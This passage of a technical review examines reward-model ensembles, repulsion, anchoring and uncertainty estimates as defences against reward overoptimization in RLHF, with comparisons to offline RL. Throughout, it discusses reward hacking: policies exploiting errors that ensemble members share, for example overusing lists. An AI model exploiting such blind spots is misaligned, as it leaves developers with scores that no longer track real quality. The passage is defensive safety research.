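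The choice of network mattered about as much. On the waterbirds and the household objects, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, and no combination was best on both datasets. Which network did better even depended on the unlabelled data. In one test with D-BAT, a simple network scored 89 percent and a ResNet 57 percent. When only the unlabelled images were changed, the simple network scored 55 percent and the ResNet 77 percent.

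Adding members didn't help D-BAT when it used the second-best network on the waterbirds data, where its best member was 57.1 percent accurate with either two members or five. Benoit and colleagues also prove that there can be almost twice as many rules as test inputs, with any two rules agreeing on at most half of those inputs, and still be no rule that beats guessing. Flexible networks can disagree in far more ways than are useful, and the methods succeed when the network's inductive bias favours sensible alternatives.

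These results are for the best member, which Benoit and colleagues assumed someone could identify. Conservative scoring can't identify that member, but it needs only a member that doesn't overrate what the policy has found, not one that is right about everything. Their figures may therefore understate how well reward ensembles work in this respect.

### Which responses to use

The policy's own responses are the natural inputs for repulsion in a reward ensemble. They are unlabelled, easy to produce, and closer than any other text to what the ensemble members will have to score. The image results support this choice, but moving from images to responses raises several difficulties that nobody has tested.

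The policy changes during training. Suppose the ensemble has learned that longer answers are better. This may usually be true of responses from the initial policy, so repulsion has few examples that separate length from real quality. After heavy optimization, the longer answer is often the worse one. The share of pairs on which the shortcut is right, which Benoit and colleagues varied, would therefore fall during a single run, and a fixed set of early samples could miss the region where the members need to disagree. Refreshing the samples would mean continuing to train the reward models alongside the policy.

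Members might also learn to recognize the repulsion inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when telling labelled from unlabelled data is easier than learning a new feature. If the labelled responses come from an older model, and the repulsion inputs come from a newer one that often opens with a compliment, a member could adopt arbitrary preferences for responses that open with a compliment while keeping its old preferences for the rest. It would then disagree with the others on the new policy's responses, but the disagreement would not be useful. Drawing labelled and unlabelled responses from the same models would make the repulsion inputs harder to recognize.

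Mixing many kinds of response into one batch can weaken the repulsion on the ones that matter most, because the median heuristic sets the bandwidth from the whole batch. If two members' margins differ by 0.1 on a pair, the push on that difference is about 4.6 when the pair is alone in the batch. Adding another pair on which they differ by 1.0 reduces it to 0.046. Errors that the members nearly share would therefore get more repulsion in separate batches, for example batches of responses that every member scores highly. The drawback is that such batches also contain the policy's best responses.

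### Heads, adapters or full copies

A repulsive ensemble can be very small. A linear head that maps a 4,096-number embedding to one score has 4,097 parameters, so ten heads have about 41,000. The five LoRA adapters of Zhai and colleagues had roughly 88 million parameters for a seven-billion-parameter model. Five full copies of that model have 35 billion parameters, and kernel repulsion needs scores from all five at every training step.

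D-BAT's sequential training uses less memory, because each new member needs only the earlier members' predictions, which a developer can compute once and store if the repulsion inputs stay fixed. Unlabelled data add time and memory in every design. Lee and colleagues estimate that adding an unlabelled batch to the labelled one about doubles the time and memory a training step takes.

Whether heads on frozen features can differ enough depends on the features. Steger and colleagues tested this by training heads on handwritten digits, some ambiguous, with handwritten letters as repulsion inputs. On features from a ResNet, disagreement between heads distinguished letters from ambiguous digits with an AUROC of 0.981, up from 0.844 without repulsion. On features from LeNet, a much older and smaller design, repulsion raised the AUROC only from 0.790 to 0.871. This was a best case for repulsion because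 its inputs came from the same collection as the test letters, so the remaining gap suggests that LeNet's features had already merged some letters with digits. Pagliardini and colleagues criticise an earlier method that relied on a fixed encoder for the same reason.

Linear heads have another weakness against the errors that policies exploit. In the earlier example of summaries of 20 to 40 words, longer really is better, and each extra word is worth about 0.01 points. If the frozen embedding represents length as a single number, a linear head that rewards extra words at 30 must reward them equally at 120, so it can't fit the comparisons and also penalize the excess length of a 120-word summary. A member with its own trainable layers can learn a reward that rises up to 40 words and falls after that, which fits the same comparisons just as well. Linear heads could do this only if the embedding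 already contained something like a separate signal for excessive length.

DivDis avoids part of the problem by training the shared network along with its heads, so that repulsion can shape the features too. D-BAT avoids it entirely by using separate networks. LoRA adapters fall in between, since each member can alter its own internal features while adding only a small fraction of the parameters of a full copy. A sensible first experiment would be to train adapters to repel one another's margins on unlabelled policy responses, with heads on a frozen network as a low-compute comparison.

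## Whether greater disagreement is a better sign of error

Better repulsion inputs should make reward models disagree more about the responses a policy generates. But conservative scoring lowers the score of any response the models disagree about, so extra disagreement helps only if it is mostly about responses that the ensemble overrates. Papers on reward uncertainty don't always test for this, because "good uncertainty estimates" can mean several things.

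### Calibration, ranking and unfamiliar text

An ensemble can give calibrated preference probabilities, show more disagreement where it is more likely to be wrong, or show more disagreement on unfamiliar text. It can do any one of these without the other two.

Preference probabilities are calibrated if they match how often people make each choice. For example, people should choose the first response in about 70 percent of the pairs where an ensemble gives it a probability of 0.7. Calibration only constrains averages. Suppose people choose the first response 90 percent of the time in half of all pairs and 50 percent in the other half, and a reward model can't distinguish the two halves. If it gives the first response a probability of 0.7 in every pair, it is perfectly calibrated but off by 0.2 on every pair. If all members of an ensemble do the same, they never disagree. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble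 Uncertainty in Language Models* allows for such cases by dividing the loss that better knowledge could remove into a part that an ensemble can detect and a part that it can't.

Conservative scoring depends on ensemble members disagreeing most about the responses whose average score is furthest from the truth. The evidence for this in reward models is modest. Gleave and Irving found a rank correlation between disagreement and error of at most 0.36.

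Disagreement that rises on unfamiliar text is useful only if the ensemble's scores for that text are also inaccurate. If all the comparisons are in English and the policy answers a question in Portuguese, the members may disagree about the answer even though their average score is right. Penalizing disagreement would then discourage a good answer. The image experiments with repulsion mostly tested whether disagreement could pick out images unlike those in the training data.

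Disagreement among ensemble members can also represent differences in people's preferences rather than uncertainty. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains ensembles in which the share of members preferring a response matches the share of people who prefer it. If 70 percent of people prefer a terse summary, seven out of ten members should prefer it too. In an ordinary ensemble with plenty of data, all ten members would instead score the terse summary about 0.85 points higher, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7. Both ensembles describe people's preferences correctly, but only the first has members that disagree. A variance penalty on that ensemble would steer the policy away from any response that divides people's tastes.

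### What doubling the spread changes

In the table below, two members score three responses. The last two columns show what happens if each member's deviation from the mean doubles. The spread is the standard deviation of the two scores.

| Response | True reward | Scores | Error of the mean | Spread | Scores after doubling | Spread after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.9, 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7, 2.5 | 0.4 |
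| Q | 1.0 | 1.0, 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 2.5 | 1.0 |
| R | 1.0 | 2.9, 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.2 |

After doubling, the ensemble looks twice as diverse, but the order of the responses by spread is still Q, P, R. Response R has by far the largest error and the smallest spread both before and after doubling. Subtracting any multiple of the variance still leaves R above P, because R has the higher mean and the lower variance.

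Doubling the deviations quadruples the variance, so under the variance rule it has the same effect as multiplying λ by four. A developer who wants a harsher penalty can raise λ without retraining anything.

Doubling the disagreement on every pair can change an ensemble's calibration without making disagreement any better at ranking errors. Suppose two members have margins of 1 and 3 on a pair, so the average of their preference probabilities is 0.84. Doubling the gap between the margins while keeping their mean the same gives margins of 0 and 4, and the average probability falls to 0.74. If people choose the first response 74 percent of the time, the ensemble is now better calibrated on that pair.

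Function-space repulsion pushes two members apart in proportion to their existing difference, so alone it would multiply all the differences in a batch by the same factor, as in the table. The method relies on the comparisons to limit some differences more than others, which can change the order of responses by disagreement. Among responses that the comparisons leave equally undecided, the order would still depend largely on the members' initial random differences.

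### Four methods compared

The broadest comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models is *RewardUQ*, from February 2026. It tested four methods:

| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model |
| LoRA ensemble | Eight sets of LoRA matrices, each with its own linear head |
| Dropout | 20 predictions from one fine-tuned model, each with a different random part switched off |
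| Bayesian linear head | One linear head and a formula for how well the data determine its weights |

The Bayesian head gives a response with embedding z an uncertainty of √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H adds up the directions in which the chosen and rejected responses differed during training. The uncertainty is large when z points in a direction that few comparisons covered, so it measures distance from the data without using disagreement among several models.

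The researchers built these reward models on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. They then trained the reward models on three preference datasets, each with roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench.

Each method gives a response a score and an interval around it, equal to the score plus or minus β times the uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The ranking score used to compare methods is

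CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of those that were confident. It rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalizes confidence in wrong ones.

This score mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates. For example, a reward model might rank 80 of 100 pairs correctly. If it is confident about 40 of the correct predictions and four of the wrong ones, its confident predictions are right 91 percent of the time and its ranking score is 0.365. If all its intervals shrink to zero width, it is confident about every prediction, and its score rises to 0.397 even though its uncertainty estimates are less informative. The researchers partly guarded against this by requiring reasonable calibration when they chose each method's settings, and they acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs.

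The score also depends on β, which was 2 for the head ensemble and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Doubling every member's deviation from the mean has the same effect as doubling β, so it can change the score without changing the order of the responses by disagreement.

*RewardUQ* measures calibration in two ways. The first is the usual gap between predicted probabilities and actual choices, with every pair counted in both orders because the actual choice would be the same for every pair if the preferred response always came first. The second is whether the range between the upper and lower limits on each probability is wide enough. A very wide range always passes, so this measure can't show that an ensemble is more uncertain where it is more likely to be wrong.

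The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. The size of the language model and the choice between Qwen3 and Skywork mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model frozen improved a lot when they started with a Skywork model. On plain Qwen3 models, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the model's internal features. Gains shrank as the models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration error differed little between methods and was usually below 0.10.

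*RewardUQ* did not include a repulsive ensemble. It also left out policy optimization, to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the quirks of reinforcement learning. Its results therefore concern ordinary benchmark responses, and a method that does well on them may still miss the errors that optimization exposes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether greater uncertainty goes with greater error. For each method, it measures prediction error on the half of the test examples to which the method assigns the least uncertainty. On three preference datasets, ensembles and dropout generally did better than choosing half the examples at random, but the advantage varied with the dataset and the measure. The paper's own method, which adjusts its intervals to reach a target coverage rate, did best throughout. Ordinary disagreement is therefore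 a somewhat useful but unreliable sign of error.

### Holding heads near their starting points

*RewardUQ* does include a mild form of diversity pressure, in the penalty that keeps members near their random starting weights. The penalty is

(λ/d) · ‖θᵢ − θᵢ⁰‖²,

where θᵢ⁰ is the random starting point of member i and d is the number of parameters it trains.

A single weight shows why this helps. Suppose the comparisons pull the weight toward w* with strength a, and the penalty pulls it back toward the starting value wᵢ⁰ with strength λ. Minimizing a(w − w*)² + λ(w − wᵢ⁰)² gives

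wᵢ = (a·w* + λ·wᵢ⁰) / (a + λ).

Two members that start 1 apart end up λ/(a + λ) apart. If the comparisons don't affect the weight, a is zero and the members stay 1 apart. If a is 99 times λ, they end up 0.01 apart. Ordinary weight decay pulls every member toward zero instead, so both would end at the same value. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) describes a dilemma in which members overfit without regularization but become too similar away from the data with ordinary regularization.

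The method, known as anchoring, has a Bayesian justification like that of repulsion. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) proves that suitably chosen random anchor points reproduce the posterior exactly if the prior and the likelihood are both normal distributions over the weights. It also reports better results than ordinary ensembles on regression, image classification, sentiment analysis and reinforcement learning. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020) found that anchored ensembles performed poorly unless the penalty's strength was tuned, which the original method didn't allow.

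Unlike repulsion, anchoring doesn't make the ensemble members interact, so two that start with similar functions can stay similar. Its penalty also acts on the weights rather than the scores, so it preserves differences in the scores only indirectly.

*RewardUQ* reports no direct comparison of ensembles with and without the penalty. For the head ensemble, the researchers tried λ = 0, 0.1 and 1. The selected value appears to have been zero for the two smallest Qwen3 models and positive for the other eight base models. This is weak evidence that the penalty helps, because picking among the three values at random would give a positive value for at least eight of the ten models about 30 percent of the time. The researchers had also turned off weight decay, so even at λ = 0 nothing was pulling the heads toward a common point. They didn't try λ = 0 for the LoRA ensemble.

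### A penalty that fades

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of head ensemble to decide which responses to label. For each prompt, 30 language models each wrote a response, 20 heads on a frozen Skywork model scored them all, and a selection rule picked two for a larger language model to compare. The heads then trained on the new comparisons before scoring responses to the next 64 prompts.

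Here the anchoring penalty starts at a strength of 1 and shrinks by a fixed factor each round. The researchers reason that the heads are most likely to collapse onto one solution early, when the gradients are large. They tried factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. With about 61,000 prompts, there are about 950 rounds. At 0.9, the penalty falls below 1 percent of its initial strength after 44 rounds, while at 0.999 it is still at 39 percent at the end.

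The best factor followed no clear pattern. Across five selection rules and two goals, 0.9 was best twice, 0.99 five times and 0.999 three times. For one rule, the best value was 0.999 when the goal was a better policy and 0.9 when it was a better reward model. Melikidze and colleagues report no run without the penalty, but the two cases where 0.9 was best suggest that the heads can sometimes do without it for most of training. They may still have needed it at the start.

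The selection results give some indirect evidence about the heads' disagreement. The InfoMax rule picked the pair whose outcome was most uncertain and ignored predicted quality. Reward models trained on its data gained 0.297 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues count differences below 0.02 as insignificant, which includes this one. Policies trained on InfoMax's data gained 0.016 on average, less than the 0.046 for random pairs.

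InfoMax mostly chose responses from small, older models, whose quality was erratic. So the heads seem to have disagreed about responses that were hard to predict, even though those responses made poor training data.

DeltaUCB, which chooses pairs with a large predicted gap in quality while accounting for uncertainty, gained 0.339 on RewardBench 2 in the main comparison. In a separate stability test over five seeds, its average gain was only 0.282, about the same as for random pairs. The two tests may have used different settings. None of the nine rules chose pairs by the predicted gap alone, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contributed.

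### Ten heads on one model

Heads can also disagree widely without a diversity term. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the researchers first trained the whole Gemma model with a single head, then froze the model and shared it across ten heads.

The variance of the ten scores for a preferred response ranged from about 3 to 14, and its average was above 4 on every part of RewardBench. The heads' margins between the preferred and rejected responses also varied, so constant offsets can't explain all of the disagreement. In the same researchers' 2024 measurements, however, constant offsets explained most of the disagreement on reasoning problems.

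The study didn't check whether the variance was larger where the scores were wrong. Its theory assumes this by treating each learned reward as the true reward plus independent noise of known variance. This assumption leaves out errors that all the heads share.

Its policy experiment doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers trained 80 GPT-2 policies with an ordinary KL penalty and 80 with a penalty multiplied by the variance of each response. The average true reward was 0.31 with the ordinary penalty and 0.34 with the other, not a significant difference. The share of policies that did worse than the starting policy fell from 29 to 5 percent. But if the variances were as large as on RewardBench, the multiplied penalty was at least three times as strong as the ordinary one for almost every response. A uniformly stronger KL penalty might have made the policies just as safe, but the study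 didn't test one.

### The evidence on trained diversity

For reward models, then, it is unknown whether training ensemble members to differ makes their disagreement a better sign of error. Only Zhai and colleagues have directly compared ensembles with and without a diversity term, and they found at most a small improvement in calibration, which is a different property. Two recent projects use anchoring, but neither isolated its effect.

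The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would train two ensembles that differ only in the repulsion term, score the same responses with both, including outputs from heavily optimized policies, and measure each ensemble's errors against a gold reward model. They should compare the ensembles on the rank correlation between disagreement and overestimation, because it would not change if repulsion merely doubled the spread. *RewardUQ*'s public code already supports the head and LoRA ensembles, so most of the work would be adding the repulsion term and generating the optimized responses.

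## Whether a diverse ensemble holds up when a policy is optimized against it

An ensemble could do well in that experiment and still fail once developers optimize a policy against it. Held-out responses are a random sample, so an error that affects one response in a thousand hardly changes the results, but optimization searches for those rare responses.

Suppose each of five reward models badly overrates one response in 100, independently of the others, and all five overrate a further one in 1,000. Among 2,000 held-out responses, some but not all members overrate about 98, and all five overrate about two. Disagreement therefore flags 98 percent of the overrated responses. But best-of-n sampling with 60,000 draws produces about 60 responses that all five overrate, and minimum scoring selects one of them. If repulsion removed nine tenths of these shared errors, about six would remain, and minimum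 scoring would still select one. Getting as many shared errors as before would take ten times as many draws, which adds only about 2.3 nats of KL divergence.

Errors also become more common as the policy changes during training. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that as reinforcement learning went on, a growing share of the policies' responses contained at least one token (a word or piece of a word) that did not fit the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of response pairs without such tokens and 58.1 percent of pairs with them, where guessing would give 50. They tested single reward models, so the result doesn't show how many errors an ensemble's members would share.

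### What lower correlation can buy

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give a formula for how much an ensemble gains when its members' errors are less alike. Each of m models answers yes-or-no questions. A model's margin on a question is the logarithm of how many times more probable it makes the right answer than the wrong one. Across questions, every model's margin has mean 1 and variance σ², and any two models' margins have correlation η. The average of the m margins also has mean 1, and its variance is σ²(1 + η(m − 1))/m. Dividing the squared mean by that variance gives

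m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))).

The ensemble is right when its average margin is positive. If the margins are normally distributed, the chance of this is Φ(√v), where v is the value of the formula and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows v for σ² = 1, with the resulting accuracy in brackets.

| Correlation η | One model | Five models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (84.1%) | 5 (98.7%) | No limit (100%) |
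| 0.1 | 1 (84.1%) | 3.57 (97.1%) | 10 (99.9%) |
| 0.5 | 1 (84.1%) | 1.67 (90.2%) | 2 (92.1%) |

Lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 makes five models worth 3.57 independent ones instead of 1.67 and cuts their error rate by more than two thirds. At a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of any size is worth at most 2 independent models. Real evaluators may be about this correlated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* estimated that four evaluators were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56 and a limit of 1.8.

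The formula assumes yes-or-no answers, normally distributed margins, equally good models and optimal weights, which here are equal. It also assumes the questions come from a fixed distribution, and optimization breaks that assumption. In the example with 60,000 draws, the correlation between two members' errors is only about 0.09, yet the search still finds the errors they share.

Repulsion also affects η only indirectly, by making members' scores differ. The scores can differ because the members stop sharing an error or because each acquires new errors of its own. Suppose five models start with η = 0.5 and σ² = 1, and repulsion only adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each. The correlation halves to 0.25, but σ² doubles, so the formula's value falls from 1.67 to 1.25. The ceiling for an unlimited number of models stays at 2, because it equals 1/(ησ²), and ησ² is the variance the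 models share. Repulsion raises the ceiling only if it reduces this shared variance.

Wang and colleagues use outside information, a small number of examples with known answers, to fit each model's weight. The weight can be negative if the model's outputs tend to be misleading.

### Value networks trained on fixed records

The closest evidence on optimizing against a deliberately diverse ensemble comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from a fixed record of past actions without trying new ones. A value network learns from this record to predict the total future reward of taking an action in a given situation. It often overrates actions missing from the record, and a policy trained to maximize its predictions drifts toward those actions, much as a language model exploits a reward model.

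In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) first tried taking the minimum over many ordinary value networks. This worked well, but it took up to 500 networks to make a simulated one-legged robot hop. Some of the benefit of such large ensembles comes from a harsher penalty. If predictions are normally distributed, the minimum of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the minimum of 500 is about three below.

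A harsher penalty does little where the networks agree, however, and An and colleagues blamed the need for so many networks on agreement close to the recorded actions. Suppose all the networks have learned the same value for a recorded action a. For a nearby action a + kw, where w is a direction and k a small step, the variance of their predictions is approximately

k² wᵀVw,

where V is the variance matrix of the networks' gradients with respect to the action. If the gradients all point nearly the same way, there is a direction in which this variance is close to zero, and the policy can move that way without a penalty. For example, if every network predicts the same gain from bending the robot's knee further, their disagreement gives no warning when it bends too far.

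Their remedy adds the cosine similarity between the networks' gradients, measured at the recorded actions, to the training loss. Like function-space repulsion, this term acts on the functions the networks compute and ignores weight differences that don't change those functions. But it directly pushes apart only how the predictions change near the recorded actions, not the predictions themselves. That may be why it avoids the damage that Steger and colleagues saw when they applied repulsion to training images.

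The table compares average scores over four runs, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert policy scores 100. Conservative Q-learning is an earlier method that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data, without estimating uncertainty.

| Task | Conservative Q-learning | Plain ensemble | Diverse ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 movement tasks, average | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
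| Robot hand and pen, human demonstrations | 35.2 | 9.5 | 52.1 |
| Robot hand and pen, demonstrations and imitations | 27.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |

On the movement tasks, diversity hardly changed the scores but greatly reduced the number of networks needed. For the hopping robot, the diverse ensemble needed fewer than 50 networks, while a plain ensemble needed 200 to 500 on the harder datasets. Diversity improved performance most on the robot-hand task with human demonstrations, which had only 5,000 recorded steps. "Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" had reported a score of 55.8 on that task, but An and colleagues could not reproduce it. On most of the other robot-hand tasks, every method scored close to zero.

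### Independent networks

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, got strong results without a diversity term by training each network fully independently. A value network learns to match a target, which is the immediate reward plus the predicted value of the next action. An and colleagues gave all their networks one shared target, based on the lowest prediction. Ghasemipour and colleagues show mathematically that a shared pessimistic target can turn the intended penalty into a bonus. This happened for at least one action in 221 of 1,000 small simulations.

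Their own method gives each network its own target and applies the penalty only when the policy uses the predictions. They tested it on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot must cross. On the two tasks with the largest maze, the best earlier scores were 39.6 and 47.5. Four independent networks scored 46.8 and 58.2, and 64 networks scored 72.6 and 71.4. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely on the mazes. These ensembles had no diversity term, so it's unclear whether one would have helped.

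Reward models learn from comparisons, not from one another's predictions, so they don't have this flaw. Two other findings are more relevant to them. Ensembles that shared most of their parameters were unreliable on the mazes and failed at most settings, which is a concern for reward ensembles with a shared encoder. And when the record contained only expert actions, the independent ensemble needed an extra penalty on unrecorded actions. The researchers say this is because an ensemble can't predict the value of bad actions if it has never seen any. A reward ensemble trained only on comparisons between good responses might have the same problem.

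### Later results

Later work suggests that diversity can further reduce the number of networks needed. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) combines a repulsive term with an approximate Bayesian posterior. Its method learned good policies with about five networks, fewer than An and colleagues' method needed, but this result doesn't separate the effect of repulsion from that of the posterior. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reused An and colleagues' diversity term in a method that also learns to simulate the environment. Ten networks were enough on all of its movement datasets except one, which needed 30.

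The benefit of enlarging a plain ensemble depends on the task. On four maze tasks, the average score in *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rose from 56.1 with one network to 74.0 with four and 85.2 with 64. But *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) found little difference among ensembles of five or more on a hopping-robot task. *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (2025) still described the training time of such ensembles as an unsolved problem.

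Penalizing disagreement can also make a policy too cautious. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid that also contained traps with misleading rewards. The method reduced the value of an action when five value estimates or three simulated annotators disagreed about it. Over the last 100 episodes, visits to the traps fell from about 4,290 to 274, but the average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha calls the low reward intentional, because the agent gives up the traps' points. But reaching the goal was worth ten points, so the agent may often have missed it too.

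### From robots to language

These gains may not carry over to language reward models. The recorded rewards in the robot tasks are correct, so value networks err mostly by extrapolating, and diverse networks can extrapolate differently. Language reward models have another source of error, because human comparisons contain biases that every well-fitted model learns. The value networks are also small enough to train dozens of them from separate random weights, whereas a reward ensemble usually has four or five members built on the same pretrained model.

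Language also gives a policy many more ways to change its output. Near any one input, the gradients of N networks can differ in at most N − 1 independent directions. The hopping robot's actions consist of three numbers, so four networks can in principle disagree about every possible change to an action. Five linear heads on an embedding of 4,096 numbers can disagree in only four directions. In the other 4,092, all five scores change by the same amount. Much of that agreement may be correct, but a policy can exploit even one direction in which it's wrong. Five separately trained copies give more protection because they can disagree in different directions for different responses, but they're still limited to four directions near each response.

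### Rivals that need only one reward model

A developer with the resources to train several reward models could instead train one and use another safeguard against overoptimization. None of the safeguards below depends on disagreement between reward models, and all need less computation than an ensemble of full copies.

| Safeguard | What it penalizes | What it adds to one reward model | How researchers compared it with ensembles |
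|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Distance from the initial policy | The initial policy's probabilities | By optimizing policies |
| Behaviour-supported regularization | Tokens that don't fit the reward data | A second output layer | By optimizing policies |
| Pessimistic best-of-n | Responses with unusual features | A small predictor network | Not in the main experiments |
| Conformal uncertainty | Scores with wide prediction intervals | Extra outputs and a calibration set | On held-out data only |

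Dai and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Their method, behaviour-supported regularization, trains the reward model both to score its training responses and to predict each next token in them. If the policy writes a token that the model predicts to be impossible, the method gives that token the lowest possible value. It leaves the value of tokens that fit the data unchanged. The method can therefore reject a strange response even if every member of an ensemble would overrate it.

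One study compared behaviour-supported regularization with ordinary PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on the learned reward, and four-member ensembles that used either the minimum or a variance penalty. The policy had seven billion parameters, the gold model had eight billion, and the reward models ranged from 774 million to 2.7 billion. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, and the ensembles did not solve the problem. With behaviour-supported regularization, gold reward kept rising and ended highest at all three reward-model sizes.

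This result is stronger evidence against naive ensembles than against diverse ones, because the four members were not trained to differ. The KL penalty was a separate baseline, so the ensembles probably ran without one. Coste and colleagues needed a small KL penalty alongside their ensembles to eliminate overoptimization under PPO.

Behaviour-supported regularization can also miss reward hacking, because a policy can exploit a reward model with ordinary tokens. For example, lists became more common in the assistant answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Some answers in the human comparisons also contained lists, so answers that overuse them would probably count as fitting the data and pass the check.

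In the same study, behaviour-supported regularization avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences, while policies with a plain KL penalty began to overoptimize at smaller ones. Dai and colleagues argue that this happens because a limit on distance doesn't match the region where the reward model is reliable. A tight limit excludes good responses that the reward model could have judged correctly, and a loose one admits bad responses that it can't. However, the KL penalty takes little compute and is easy to combine with an ensemble.

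### Pessimism without an ensemble

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, protect best-of-n sampling by penalizing unfamiliar responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The small network's squared error then serves as the uncertainty estimate, on the assumption that it predicts features badly for responses unlike those it trained on. The program picks the response with the highest value of

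r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where T is the reward model's features and P the small network's prediction of them.

The experiment used a three-billion-parameter policy and up to 512 draws, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.2 nats. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 512 draws. The small network was trained only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the other two tests were outside its training data.

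| Rule for choosing a response | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had peaked at 79.3 percent with fewer draws, so the penalty stopped the decline and raised the best result. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, so the gain there came more from avoiding a bad reward model than from correcting it.

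The penalty seems to work partly by favoring typical, correctly formatted solutions. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, although it didn't end in the required way. With the penalty, that solution dropped to 996th. This preference is useful when the task has a checkable final answer, but it may be less useful for open-ended replies, where a typical-looking answer can still contain invented details.

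Accuracy depended heavily on which features the small network learned to predict. The best accuracy at 512 draws was 74.9 percent with a random network's features, compared with 81.0 percent with the reward model's own. Yu and colleagues also discuss an earlier method that keeps the distribution of selected responses close to the policy's own. This method prevents the decline at large n, but they report that it seldom beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

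Conformal uncertainty, the interval method from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, beat ensembles on held-out ratings. The reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating a response would get, and a calibration set determines how wide an interval must be to contain the actual rating 90 percent of the time. On the HelpSteer dataset, its most certain predictions explained 54 percent of the variation in helpfulness ratings, compared with 40 percent for an ordinary ensemble and 46 percent for a compact one.

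The method is meant to reduce the influence of responses with wide intervals during policy training. According to the abstract, it reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments include no optimized policy. The 90 percent guarantee also holds only if new responses resemble the calibration set. As the policy moves away from that set, the intervals can become too narrow, and recalibrating them would require new ratings of the policy's responses.
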